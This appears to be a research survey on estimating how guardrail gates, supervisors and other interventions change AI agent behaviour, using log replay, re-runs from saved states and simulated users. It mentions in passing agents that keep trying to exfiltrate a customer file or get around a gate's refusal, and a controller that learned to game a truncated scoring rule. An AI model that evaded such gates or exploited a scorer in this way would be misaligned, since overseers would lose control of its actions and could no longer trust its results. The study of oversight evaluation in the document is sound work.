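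Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, provide a larger comparison, with 250 airline runs and 456 retail runs in each condition. Their software also turns a written policy into rules for a gate, and they measure violations with a separate set of hand-written rules. The "on paper" rows in the table below are calculated from the log without a gate by removing the changes that the gate would have refused and keeping everything else.

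| Changes to bookings or orders | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Made without the gate | 353 | 611 |
| Made with the gate, on paper | 125 | 460 |
| Made with the gate, live | 116 | 582 |
| Violations without the gate | 234 | 188 |
| Violations with the gate, on paper | 6 | 37 |
| Violations with the gate, live | 3 | 40 |

The replay estimates for violations are almost right in both settings. The gate's rules overlap heavily with the rules used to measure violations, so a refused agent had few other ways to commit one. However, the replay estimate for the number of retail changes is 122 too low. In retail, 84% of live refusals occurred because the customer had not confirmed the change. The error message named the missing condition, so the agent could ask the customer and then propose the change again. By removing the refused call from the log, replay left out a legitimate change that the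 live agent went on to make.

### Task success errs in the other direction

When the outcome is task success, treating a refusal as a stop gives a lower bound on the success rate. The replay counts every blocked run as a failure, but an agent that continues may still finish the task. For gate 2, Zhao and colleagues' replay predicted a success rate of 33.4%. The live runs showed, with 95% confidence, that the rate was at least 39.0%.

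The two errors can combine to reverse a decision. Zhao and colleagues decided in advance to approve a gate if the data showed with 95% confidence that harm was at most 25% and success at least 37%. On the live results, this rule rejects gate 1 for too much harm and approves gate 2. A company that took the replayed figures at face value would instead approve gate 1, with a harm rate of 24.45%, and reject gate 2 for its low predicted success. Skipping the blocked calls leads to the right decision on both gates, but Zhao and colleagues added that reading after the experiment, so it was not a forecast.

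A gate can raise the success rate above what it was without one. In Zhang and colleagues' airline runs, 39% succeeded without the gate. Of the 100 recorded runs, the gate fired on 24, all of which had failed, so treating the refusals as stops would have left success at 39%. If all 24 runs had instead succeeded after the refusal, the rate would have been 63%. These two rates are the worst-case bounds. With the gate live, 54% of runs succeeded, an improvement of 15 points (95% confidence interval 4 to 26).

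In one live run, a refusal helped the agent reach the correct outcome. A simulated customer asked to cancel a booking that did not qualify for cancellation, and the agent tried to cancel it. The gate's refusal message listed the conditions for cancellation. The agent then explained to the customer why none of them applied and did not cancel the booking.

Yu and colleagues' results show how misleading it could be to predict success from the actions a gate would stop in recorded runs. In recorded airline runs that succeeded, their gate would have refused 31 of 43 flight changes and 5 of 6 new bookings. In most of these cases, the agent had made a second change after only one confirmation, and a live agent could ask for another. In live airline runs, success rose from 39.2% to 47.6% with the gate, though the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 18.0.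 In retail, success went from 52.4% to 50.2%, a difference well within random variation.

Yu and colleagues therefore use replayed refusals to measure how often a rule fires, not to predict live outcomes. This count is still useful for finding broken rules. In a telecoms setting, the policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but their software turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. In replay, the rule refused 47 of 49 payment requests from successful runs, which revealed the mistake before anyone used the rule on a live agent.

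Replay can also identify gates that are not worth a live test. Zhang and colleagues' gate fired in only 7 of 200 recorded runs with a second agent, so it could change the success rate by at most 3.5 points if it had no effect on the other runs. In the live test, success went from 73.0% to 75.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. For a third agent, the researchers had decided in advance to run a live test only if the gate fired in at least 15% of recorded runs. It fired in 3 of 100, so they skipped the test. The upper bound holds even though replay cannot predict what the agent would do after a refusal. It would fail if the gate deterred the agent from trying some actions, because the gate would then affect runs in which it never fired.

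### Keeping the rest of the recording

Skipping a blocked call and keeping the rest of the log can either understate or overstate a gate's effect. Suppose the log shows an agent trying twice to upload a customer file to an outside server, and the gate blocks the first attempt. If the live agent would have given up after that refusal, keeping the second upload understates the gate's effect. If the log instead shows only one attempt, and the live agent would have tried another server after being blocked, removing that attempt overstates the effect. The first error was larger for both of Zhao and colleagues' gates, but the second could be larger with another agent.

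The same reading can overstate how much useful work gets done. *AgentGuard* (2026) added 15 learned guardrails to a coding agent, and three reviewers classified the effect on each of 300 runs. In 55 of them, the intervention caused the agent to leave some harmless and feasible work undone. A replay that kept every later step would count that work as finished.

Engineers ran into this problem in video streaming before AI agents became common. A video player downloads a film in short chunks and chooses a picture quality for each. Higher-quality chunks are larger, so they may arrive too late and make the video stall. To compare rules for choosing the quality, engineers replay recorded download speeds through a simulated player. This method assumes that the new rule would not have changed the recorded speeds, which *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) calls the "exogenous trace"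 assumption.

Their basic replay simulator updates the amount of video waiting in the player as follows:

b_next = max(0, b − s/r) + T

Here b is the number of seconds of video already downloaded, s is the size of the next chunk, r is the recorded download speed, and T is the length of the chunk in seconds. If the download time s/r is longer than b, the video stalls. But r depends partly on s. A connection takes time to reach full speed, so the speeds recorded under a rule that chooses small chunks may be lower than the network could deliver.

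For example, suppose the player has three seconds of video buffered and a new rule chooses a chunk of 4 megabits. The logged speed, measured on the small chunks the old rule chose, is 1 megabit per second. At that speed, the new chunk takes four seconds to download, so the simulator predicts a one-second stall. If the larger chunk would have downloaded at 2 megabits per second, it would have taken two seconds and caused no stall.

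Alomar and colleagues measured the effect with data from Puffer, a streaming service that had randomly assigned five such rules to more than 230,000 viewing sessions. They left out the sessions under one rule and replayed another rule's sessions to predict how much video the players would have waiting under the omitted rule. The predictions were closer to the results of the rule used in the recorded sessions than to those of the omitted rule. Replacing the formula with a neural network did not help, because the network still took the recorded speeds as given.

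The error was large enough to make the better rule look worse. The replay simulator predicted that one adjusted rule would cause 1.34 times as much stalling as an established rival, but when the researchers deployed it on Puffer, it caused only 0.7 times as much. The simulator reused a recording that should have changed with the rule, so its error could go in either direction, unlike the error from replaying a gate that ends the run.

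Alomar and colleagues' simulator assumes only that the choice of quality does not affect the underlying network conditions, such as the capacity of the slowest link. It estimates those conditions from the recording and then predicts the speed that a different chunk would have achieved, rather than reusing the recorded speed. Random assignment makes this possible, because network conditions should have the same distribution under every rule. In tests on the Puffer data, the simulator's errors in predicting the stall rate were at most 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for ordinary replay.

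The same repair is harder for an agent's log. The Puffer recordings contained downloads of many sizes under five rules, so the simulator could learn how speed changes with size. A log made without a gate contains no refusals, so a simulator can't learn from it how the agent responds to one.

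## The case for re-running the agent from a saved point

Re-running the agent from a saved point can show how it responds to a refusal, which a log made without a gate cannot. The re-run keeps the recorded steps up to the refusal, after which the real agent produces new behaviour.

Re-running the agent from a saved point has two advantages over starting each task afresh. The continuations with and without the intervention share a history, so luck in the early steps cannot make one group look better. And only the runs that the intervention would affect need new computation.

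### The procedure

Take the retailer's agent that refunded $80 at step six of a recorded run. To find out what it would have done under a $50 limit, the retailer would:

1. Apply the new rule to the log to find the first deviation, which is step six.
2. Restore the order database and any files to their state after step five.
3. Restore the agent's side: the messages it had read and written, and the number of steps and retries it had left.
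4. Check that the restored state matches the recorded one.
5. Refuse the refund and show the agent the refusal message.
6. Let the same model, with the same settings, continue to the end of the run, and score the result as in the original.

One of the two common ways to restore the environment is to save copies of it during the original run. Zhao and colleagues did this in their experiment with two retry gates, saving the agent's sandbox before every step that the monitoring model rated as even slightly doubtful. This produced 16,456 copies over 7,200 runs, at about 3 seconds per copy and 61 MB per run. The saving rule did not depend on any particular gate, so the same copies served both. The researchers later worked out that 6,332 copies would have been enough to estimate harm, because a gate with a fixed threshold can only fire for the first time at a step that scores higher than every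 step before it.

The other way is to execute the recorded actions again from the beginning. Canale and Soulis do this in their simulated back office, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. Before they intervene, their software checks that every response from the environment matches the recording byte for byte.

Restoration can fail, so the check is necessary. In an early version of Zhao and colleagues' procedure, restorations to later steps failed all ten checks, so the researchers did not use them. In the two-gate experiment, all 3,961 continuations were valid. But these checks compared only the files in the sandbox, so they would have missed differences anywhere else.

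The last step can also go wrong. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, used re-runs to train a controller, a small model that selects the kind of action an agent takes next. In a customer-service setting, they cut off each continuation after a fixed number of turns to save computation. The benchmark's scoring program gave zero to any run that had not ended on its own, and the only action that ended a run immediately was handing the customer over to a person. The trained controller chose the handover at all 6,771 decisions in the test. Liu and colleagues concluded that the truncation caused this result, so it was not evidence about the controller.

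### Why a re-run needs a placebo

Since an agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway, Canale and Soulis compare each correction with a placebo re-run from the same step. Their score, which they call causal repair, is

ρ(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ Y_j(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Y_j(t, a_t)

Here t is the step, a′ is the replacement action, a_t is the agent's original action, and Y_j is 1 if continuation j completes the task and 0 otherwise. Each sum runs over k = 5 continuations, so scoring one correction takes ten continuations in total.

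One of their failed runs had 44 steps and ended with a missing or incomplete e-mail to a customer about compensation for late deliveries. Thirteen models each proposed a correction, including these three:

| Correction | Successes with correction | Successes with placebo | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a particular order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
| Pay a different refund at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |
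| Send a different e-mail at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |

The placebo has to start from the same step as the correction because the placebo's success rate differs between steps, although some of this variation is surely luck.

Across the whole benchmark, the agents succeeded in 27.7% of continuations when they repeated their own action at a random step. A "correction" that changed nothing would therefore have scored 27.7 points without a placebo, but it scored −0.6 points when compared with one.

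That rate is high considering how Canale and Soulis selected the runs. They kept a failed run only if the agent had failed at least two of three attempts at the task, and had then succeeded in at most one of five re-runs from its first irreversible action. This left 62 failures. They also tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, which passed 92% of its tasks. In 210 first attempts, they found only three tasks that it failed at least twice in three attempts. When they re-ran those failures without correction, the agent succeeded 60%, 80% and 80% of the time, so all three were useless for testing corrections.

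A different kind of placebo can show which part of an intervention works. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent doing household tasks in a text-based simulation an outdated description of its surroundings, then tested a "refresh" that made it look again. In one experiment with 67 tasks, the refresh raised the success rate by 13.4 percentage points. A placebo refresh that ran the same query but hid the result raised it by 10.4 points, and rescued eight of the ten tasks that the full refresh had rescued. Most of the benefit therefore did not depend on the new information, and comparing the full refresh only with no refresh would not have shown this.

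### Repairing a failure and preventing one

xAI's Grok 4.7 had the highest score on the 62 failures, at +51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63). Canale and Soulis warn against reading the scores as a ranking, because none of the 78 pairwise differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model repaired.

Scoring by re-run also penalises a shortcut that works on other benchmarks, which is to always name the last step as the one where the run went wrong. Most tests of failure diagnosis compare a model's answer with the opinion of a human or model annotator. According to research that Canale and Soulis cite, the shortcut matches the annotator's answer 67% to 96% of the time on such tests. When Canale and Soulis forced OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to correct the last step of every run, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1, a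 loss of 17.1 points (95% confidence interval 6 to 28).

These scores measure repair with hindsight, since the models knew that the run had failed and could read all of it. Canale and Soulis also tested models as supervisors. Each supervisor followed a recorded run without knowing whether it would fail, and was allowed to replace one irreversible action. Canale and Soulis again used re-runs to determine the score.

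On the same 62 failures, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 14.5 points lower as a supervisor, intervening without hindsight, than as a diagnostician with hindsight (95% confidence interval 5 to 23). In 81% of the failing runs, its intervention made the agent read something instead of redoing the pending action, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. It also often intervened before the step it later named as a diagnostician, so the agent could repeat its mistake afterwards. The three other models tested in both roles showed no clear difference, so this gap may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol. Still, a company that wants to know what a reviewer would prevent should re-run the agent with the interventions the reviewer chose using only the information available at the time.

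### Re-running the two retry gates

Zhao and colleagues' two-gate experiment is the best test of whether re-runs predict what happens live. The researchers could not decide from the log alone whether to approve either gate, so they re-ran every logged run in which a gate would have blocked a call. In each re-run, they refused the call and kept the gate active for the rest of the run. They finalised their predictions before reading the live results.

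Gate 2 would never have fired in 4,271 of the 7,200 logged runs, and 387 of these were harmful. In another 92, it would have fired only at the last step, when the agent could do nothing more, and 23 of these had already caused harm. When the remaining 2,837 were re-run, 730 led to harm. The estimated harm rate with gate 2 is therefore (387 + 23 + 730) / 7,200, or 15.8%.

| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
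| Logged runs with a blocked call | 1,032 | 2,929 |
| Harm rate from log and re-runs | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate with the live gate | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Live minus estimate, in points (90% interval) | 0.8 (0.3 to 1.4) | 0.7 (0.1 to 1.3) |

Both differences are within the preregistered margin of 1.5 points, but neither interval includes zero, so the re-runs probably understated harm slightly. In two other comparisons, with a weaker bash agent and with the airline agent, live harm was again higher than the estimate, but only by about 0.1 points.

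The re-runs also led to the same decisions as the live runs: gate 2 passed and gate 1 did not. For gate 2, the estimates from the log and re-runs were at most 16.6% for harm (the limit was 25%) and at least 38.9% for task success (the minimum was 37%).

The continuations took 31,706 calls to the agent's model, about 15% of the 204,875 used to test both gates live. This comparison overstates the savings from re-runs in two ways. First, it leaves out the 102,779 calls used to make the log, which would raise the share to 66%. Second, the live test was larger than necessary. Zhao and colleagues estimated afterwards that 2,232 live runs per gate would have led to the correct decision on both gates about 90% of the time. That smaller test would have taken twice as many calls as the re-runs, but only about half as many as the log and re-runs together. Re-runs therefore save computation mainly for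 a company that already has suitable logs and saved states, or that has many gates to test on the same log. Other companies might still choose re-runs to avoid exposing users to an untested gate.

### How restoration error limits what re-runs can show

A re-run is informative only if the agent behaves as it would have live from the same point. Let γ be the largest possible difference between the probability of harm in a restored continuation and in a live one. If m is the share of runs whose outcome depends on a re-run, restoration error can shift the estimated harm rate by at most m × γ.

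Suppose that the true harm rate is below the company's limit by an amount ζ. If m × γ is at least ζ, the restoration error could account for the whole gap, and Zhao and colleagues prove that no number of re-runs can then reliably show that the gate is safe. If m × γ is smaller than ζ, they prove that the average number of re-runs needed is at least

n = kl(1 − β, α) / kl(p, p + ζ/m − γ)

where p is the probability of harm in a re-run, α is the accepted risk of approving an unsafe gate, and β is the accepted risk of failing to approve this one. The function kl(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)) measures how easily data can distinguish a probability of x from one of y.

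For gate 2, m is about 0.35, p about 0.17 and ζ about 0.09. With α at 5% and β at 10%, the formula gives these minimums:

| Restoration error γ | Re-runs needed, on average |
|---|---|
| 0 | at least 15 |
| 0.1 | at least 36 |
| 0.2 | at least 210 |
| 0.27 or more | no number is enough |

A live test that doesn't use the log would need at least about 95 runs, so re-runs lose their advantage well before γ reaches 0.2. These run counts are theoretical minimums for the harm limit alone, and they assume that the log already determines the harm rate in all other runs. Gate 2 met the task-success requirement by a much smaller margin, so the real decision took far more runs.

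Nobody knows γ in practice. The close match between estimated and live harm rates does not reveal it, because overstating harm after one kind of refusal can offset understating it after another, and these errors might not cancel out for a third gate. Zhao and colleagues propose that the company declare in advance how much restoration error it will allow for, and add the resulting shift to the upper limit on harm.

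### Results that change when repeated

One objection to re-running is that repeating it from the same decision point often gives a different answer. Liu and colleagues collected 1,036 decision points from ToolSandbox, a benchmark in which agents use tools on behalf of simulated users. At each point, they ran the agent once for every permitted kind of action, such as asking the user or searching for information. They forced that action for one turn and then let the agent continue freely. When they did this three times with different random seeds, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points, or 48%.

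Setting a model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next word, does not make its output reproducible. Small numerical differences between servers can change which word is most probable. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, 14 of 40 inputs produced different outputs on different server processes, even with the same seeds.

Judging by one continuation can also mislead, because it doesn't account for how large the differences are. In an example by Liu and colleagues, an action scores 0.9 points more than its alternative 11% of the time and 0.1 points less otherwise. The action is better on average, by 0.11 × 0.9 − 0.89 × 0.1 = 0.01 points, but the alternative scores higher in 89% of single comparisons.

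Re-runs can be defended because averages over many runs are much more stable than individual results, and the estimates for the two gates need only the average. In all three of Liu and colleagues' repetitions, the same kind of action did best overall, and their controller's advantage over always choosing it was 0.009, 0.010 and 0.013 on their utility scale. Canale and Soulis found the same pattern when they asked one model to diagnose all 62 failures a second time. Its overall score went from +37.1 to +33.5, while its score on an individual failure changed by 21 points on average.

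Someone who does need to know the best action at one particular point has to run many continuations. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard statistical rule for identifying the best of three actions. When the best action succeeded 40 percentage points more often than the next best, 128 continuations per action were enough to identify it in 97.9% of trials. When the gap was 6 points, 512 continuations per action were enough in fewer than 0.1% of trials.

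### Gains that turned into losses

When Liu and colleagues scored their controller on stored re-runs, it chose better actions than any fixed choice. But when it directed the agent through whole tasks, the benchmark score fell by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. On task families left out of its training, the score fell by 0.19 with one agent and 0.16 with another.

The re-runs had measured a different intervention from the controller's. Each re-run changed a single turn and then let the agent continue on its own, whereas the controller overruled the agent at 93% of its decisions. After the controller's first few changes, the agent was in situations that no re-run had covered.

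Liu and colleagues then added a rule that permanently returns control to the agent once the controller has proposed the same kind of action three times in a row. With this rule, the controller intervened at 23% of decisions, and the score was 0.034 higher than the unassisted agent's. This gain is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval includes zero once it allows for differences between task families. A simple schedule that forced one fixed action about as often did not do clearly worse than the controller.

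This is a strong argument against adding up the effects of separate re-runs, but not against re-runs that match the planned intervention. Zhao and colleagues kept their gates active throughout each continuation, so a second refusal could follow the first, as it could in live use. Xiao and colleagues avoided the problem by limiting their system to one refresh per run. They used re-runs of 93 tasks to learn when a refresh was worth the risk, then tested the resulting policy on 75 other tasks, each with correct, outdated or missing information. The success rate rose from 70.3% to 73.3% (95% confidence interval for the gain: 0.7 to 5.7 percentage points).

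### The same winner at very different success rates

Researchers who report only which action did best can give a false impression of reliability. Xu and colleagues prove that we cannot work out how often an action succeeds from the fact that it won. Suppose two actions succeed with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. If we swap successes with failures, and then swap the two actions, the probabilities become 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The difference between the two actions' results stays the same in every trial, so the record of winners and ties does too, and we could not tell from it whether the actions usually succeed or usually fail, however many re-runs we collected.

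Separate sets of re-runs can agree on the best action only because every action failed. Xu and colleagues restored 12 failed runs of a coding benchmark and let OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna retry, verify its work or hand over to a replacement agent. They compared two independent sets of re-runs, with one continuation per action, and found that the sets agreed on the best action or actions 85.4% of the time. In every case of agreement, all three actions had failed in both sets and so tied for best. The chosen actions succeeded in only 1.4% of further re-runs.

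Agreement can also fall without the chosen actions getting worse. In a set of planning tasks, it dropped from 40.4% to 8.3% when the researchers ran four continuations per action instead of one, because the extra data broke ties. The success rate of the chosen actions stayed at about 76%.

The remedy needs no extra runs, because the re-runs have already produced the missing numbers. Xu and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate across all actions, the success rate of the chosen action on separate re-runs, and how often agreement came from universal failure. An average effect can also hide the tasks an intervention ruins, so Xiao and colleagues count those separately from the tasks it rescues. Among 106 tasks in which the agent had outdated information, a refresh rescued 17 and ruined 10. When the agent had correct information, a refresh rescued two and ruined six.

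### Services and people that nobody can restore

A company can restore its own files and databases, but it can't undo what has happened outside them. It can't take back an e-mail that a customer has read. If a re-run contacts a real payment service, it may pay a second refund. Other customers may have bought the last item in stock since the original run. None of the experiments above had this problem. Canale and Soulis's agents worked alone in a simulated company, and Xiao and colleagues' agent worked in a simulated house. Zhao and colleagues used language models as the airline customers.

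It may also be impossible to restore the agent. Companies that rent a model from a provider cannot stop the provider from updating it, and a re-run with the updated model would show how a different agent reacts. Canale and Soulis point out that open-weight models, which produced 66% of the failed runs in their study, do not have this problem because anyone can download and keep them.

Re-running is useful even when only some runs can be restored. When Zhao and colleagues' early procedure failed its checks at later steps, they re-ran only the runs in which the gate blocked the first action, since these needed only a fresh start. For the others, they kept the worst-case bounds from the log. A company whose agent uses outside services could similarly re-run only the runs that touched just its own systems before the block and could continue on copies of them. For the rest, it could assume the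 best and worst outcomes to get a range for the effect. The more of its work an agent does with other people and companies, the wider that range will be. For a customer-service agent, almost every continuation depends on how a simulated customer replies.

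## The case for simulated users, and the objection to it

The effect of many interventions depends on how people react, as well as how the agent does. If an agent refuses a refund, the customer might argue, rephrase the request or give up. Neither a log nor a restored sandbox can show which the customer would do, so researchers often have a language model play the customer. They usually give it a persona, a short description of the person it should act as.

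### The same persona in both conditions

Researchers can copy a persona and have one copy talk to the current agent and the other to a new version. The copies start from the same description, and nothing that happens to one affects the other. This appears to get around Holland's Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference, because researchers see the same simulated person's outcome under each condition. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) add in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* that such pairs could show how an effect varies between types of people, which an ordinary trial can only infer by comparing groups.

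Simulated users also cost little to run, and a faulty agent can't harm them. A company could find out how a new version treats a confused or indebted customer before any real customer uses it.

There is some evidence that simulated people respond to treatments roughly as real people do. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, cite research in which GPT-4's predicted effects for 70 US studies had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects but were systematically too large. They also cite a study in which simulations of 11 behavioural-economics experiments replicated only about half of the average effects.

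Copies of a persona can give different answers under the same condition. Kutzner and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure this variation before they interpret any difference between conditions, much as Canale and Soulis do with placebo re-runs. A persona is also only a description, so an intervention's effect on it corresponds at best to the average effect among real people who fit that description.

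### A simulated A/B test on Amazon

In *AGENT A/B*, Lu, Hsu and colleagues (2025) used simulated shoppers to test a change to a website. They first interviewed six people who run large A/B tests in e-commerce. The interviewees said that a test takes three months to more than a year from idea to decision, and that teams compete for user traffic.

The test compared two versions of Amazon's filter panel, which lets shoppers narrow their search results. The new version hid any filter that scored below 80% for similarity to the shopper's search. The researchers generated 100,000 personas, drew 1,000 of them, and assigned 500 to each version. Each persona had a shopping task, such as finding a smart speaker under $40 with good reviews, and could take up to 20 actions on the live site. Amazon ran the same test in parallel on 2 million real users.

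| Average per session | People, full panel | Simulated, full panel | Simulated, reduced panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 6.40 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| Products opened | 6.96 | 1.87 | 2.09 |
| Filters clicked | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Purchases | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| All actions | 15.96 | 6.05 | 6.60 |

With the reduced panel, 414 of the 500 simulated shoppers bought something, compared with 403 with the full panel. Lu and colleagues report this increase as statistically significant, but a standard test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.4. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a decrease of 2.6 percentage points to an increase of 7.0, so the result could easily be chance. They also report that the direction matched the human test, but a simulation with no predictive value would match it half the time.

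The simulated shoppers used the site very differently from people. Filter clicks made up about 10% of their actions but only 2% of people's, so a change to the filters could well affect the simulated shoppers more. Each persona also saw only one of the two panels, so the experiment didn't use the main advantage of simulation, which is that the same persona can be shown both.

The 1,000 sessions cost about $2,925, whereas Lu and colleagues put the cost of a typical industry study with 1,000 people at $100,000. Reliably detecting a difference of 2.2 points would take roughly 4,800 simulated shoppers per panel, or about $28,000 in total, which is still cheap. Lu and colleagues recommend the system only as a pilot before a test with real users. Adding shoppers reduces only random error, so it doesn't help if the treatment changes who the simulated shoppers are.

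### How a treatment can change the simulated user

In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Victoria Lin and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, argue that this happens routinely. In their example, a model plays two users, both described only as "a 30-year-old man". One talks to a health coach that discusses his exercise in technical terms, and the other to a coach that keeps to generalities. In language models' training data, people who have technical conversations about exercise are more often serious athletes. The model may therefore start to answer as an athlete in the first conversation and as someone less active in the second. Lin and colleagues call this user drift.

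In a real trial, things happen in the order X, L, A, Y. A person already has all their traits X, the researchers record a few of them as L, the person receives treatment A, and the outcome Y follows. A language model works in the order L, A, X, Y. It reads the persona and the treatment, infers the missing traits from both, and then produces the outcome. The average outcomes are therefore:

Real trial: Σₓ E[Y | a, x, L] × P(x | L)

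Simulation: Σₓ E[Y | a, x, L] × P(x | a, L)

Each sum runs over the possible sets of traits x. In the real trial, the mix of people is the same under both treatments, but in the simulation it depends on the treatment a, as it would if people had chosen their own coach.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that athletes are harder to please and that everyone rates the technical coach one point higher than the general one:

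| | Athlete's rating | Less active man's rating | Share of athletes the model plays | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical coach | 6 | 8 | 80% | 6.4 |
| General coach | 5 | 7 | 20% | 6.6 |

In the simulation, the technical coach looks 0.2 points worse. Lin and colleagues show that the true effect equals the observed one minus the average bias from drift. Changing the share of athletes from 20% to 80% lowers either coach's average by 1.2 points, so the true effect is −0.2 + 1.2 = 1 point in the technical coach's favour. Drift could also exaggerate an effect or produce an apparent one where none exists.

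Gui and Toubia had found the same fault in simulated shopping. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, whether a customer would buy each of 40 grocery products at 11 different prices. When they raised a product's price, the simulated customers also reported having paid more for it last time and gave higher prices for its competitors. As the price rose from zero, simulated demand first increased and then fell. Among 991 real survey respondents, demand fell as the price rose.

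*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) offers a partial defence by pointing out that human subjects also fill in details that an experiment leaves out, and may do so differently under different treatments. A person who sees a high price might assume that the shop is expensive. But seeing the price can't change what that person paid last month, and a person doesn't become an athlete by talking to a technical coach.

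### Measuring drift in book and film recommendations

Lin and colleagues tested for drift in conversations between a recommendation agent and simulated users, whose personas used the ages and sexes of real survey respondents and film raters. The agent discussed one of five books or one of five films, with instructions to be either positive or negative about it. After several turns, the researchers asked the simulated user how likely they were to read the book or watch the film, on a scale from 1 to 4.

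To detect drift, they asked about things that the agent's attitude should not change: citizenship, race, political party, political ideology, and whether the user had already heard of the title. They put each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that one answer could not influence another. For each persona, they compared the answers under the two conditions using the total variation distance:

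TVD = ½ Σ_z | P(z | positive, L) − P(z | negative, L) |

Here z runs over the possible answers. If a persona has heard of the book in 60% of the positive conversations and 40% of the negative ones, the TVD is 0.2.

They then tried to remove the drift by fixing more traits. In each round, they asked the simulated users about two more traits under both conditions, picked one of the answers at random for each persona, and wrote it into both copies of the persona. The first rounds covered general facts such as region, income and religion. Later rounds covered traits closer to the task, such as favourite genres and whether the user reads reviews before choosing.

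Before any adjustment, answers differed between the conditions for most of the six models, but the size of the difference varied widely. Fixing traits clearly reduced the TVD for Google's Gemma 4 31B with both books and films, but hardly changed it for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated effect of the agent's attitude shifted over the first few rounds and then settled.

Some of the measured drift is noise. Most models had 30 conversations per persona and condition, few enough that a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers gives a TVD of about 0.10 by chance. Gemini 3 Flash had only five, which raises the figure to about 0.25. A fuller persona may also make answers more consistent, which would lower the TVD even if the real drift stayed the same. Comparing two batches of conversations from the same condition, as Kutzner and colleagues recommend, would show how much of the TVD is noise.

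Better models may not solve the problem. Lin and colleagues suspect that stronger models drift more because they are better at inferring who they are supposed to be. The two weakest models drifted least in the film conversations, but the weakest model drifted most in a separate experiment with opinion surveys.

### What fixing traits can repair

If both copies of the health-coaching persona say that the man is a serious athlete, the choice of coach has much less effect on how athletic the model assumes he is. Fixing a trait removes the bias that came from the model inferring it differently in each condition, provided the model sticks to the description. The traits have to be relevant, though. In the opinion surveys, adding region, income, education and marital status, the kinds of facts researchers usually put in personas, at first increased the drift for several models.

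The repair doesn't cover traits that nobody thought to ask about. A stable estimate is weak evidence that no such traits still affect it, because adding more traits of the same kind may have stopped making a difference. The experiment had no human readers or viewers, so nobody knows whether the estimates settled at the right values. The drift questions can also miss the problem. With books, some models gave similar demographic answers under both conditions while the estimated effect was still changing.

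Adding traits also creates problems. Models retain less of a long description, and the added answers come from simulated users who have already drifted. Drawing these answers equally from both conditions makes the two groups alike, but both may still differ from a company's actual customers.

A trait may also gain too much influence just because the persona mentions it. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a competing drink, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, a rule that few real shoppers follow so strictly. In another of their tests, adding psychological traits to the demographic ones made predictions more accurate at first, then less accurate. The shifts in Lin and colleagues' estimates could therefore come partly from the added traits changing how simulated users respond, not only from removing bias.

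Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model that the price was set at random and ask it to predict what a customer would do. This reduced the average error in purchase probabilities for every model they tested, by 1% to just over 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the error fell from 0.53 to 0.40, which is still very large for a probability. Most of the improvement came from training the model on people's answers about other types of product, collected in a real experiment. This alone reduced the error to 0.13, and combining both methods reduced it to 0.11.

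### Customers who are too easy to serve

Even without drift, simulated users may react differently from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people, who played the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, with 31 simulators working with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators tended to give all the details at once, stay polite and quietly try something else when the agent made a mistake.

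Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

Some of this error cancels out when researchers compare two versions of an agent using the same simulator, but not if the intervention matters more for difficult customers. Having a reviewer make the agent ask for missing details would look nearly useless if the simulated customers never leave any out. A retry gate might look safer than it is, because polite customers press the agent less to get around a refusal. The airline experiments by Zhao and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues used simulated customers, so their live results may share this weakness.

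Making simulators more realistic is difficult. When Zhou and colleagues told one simulator how real customers behave, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then checking the conclusions with people on a smaller set of tasks.

### A question that gets no answer

A simulated user also needs something that can respond to it. *LiveSim* (Xu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) simulated viewers of live streams, many of them fraudulent, in which the streamer tries to persuade viewers to follow, send a private message or join a private group. The simplest method, letting a simulated viewer act freely while the recorded stream plays, fails when the viewer asks a question that nobody asked in the original, because the recorded streamer never answers it. The simulated viewer then loses trust,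 asks again, and trusts the streamer even less. Log replay has the same fault, except that here the user is live and everyone else is recorded.

The researchers measured how closely simulated viewers matched real ones on who took one of these risky steps. They used the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. On the same tenth of the test data, one model scored 50.3 when the researchers reset the simulated viewer's history to the real viewer's after every step, but only 7.1 when the simulated viewer acted freely against the recording.

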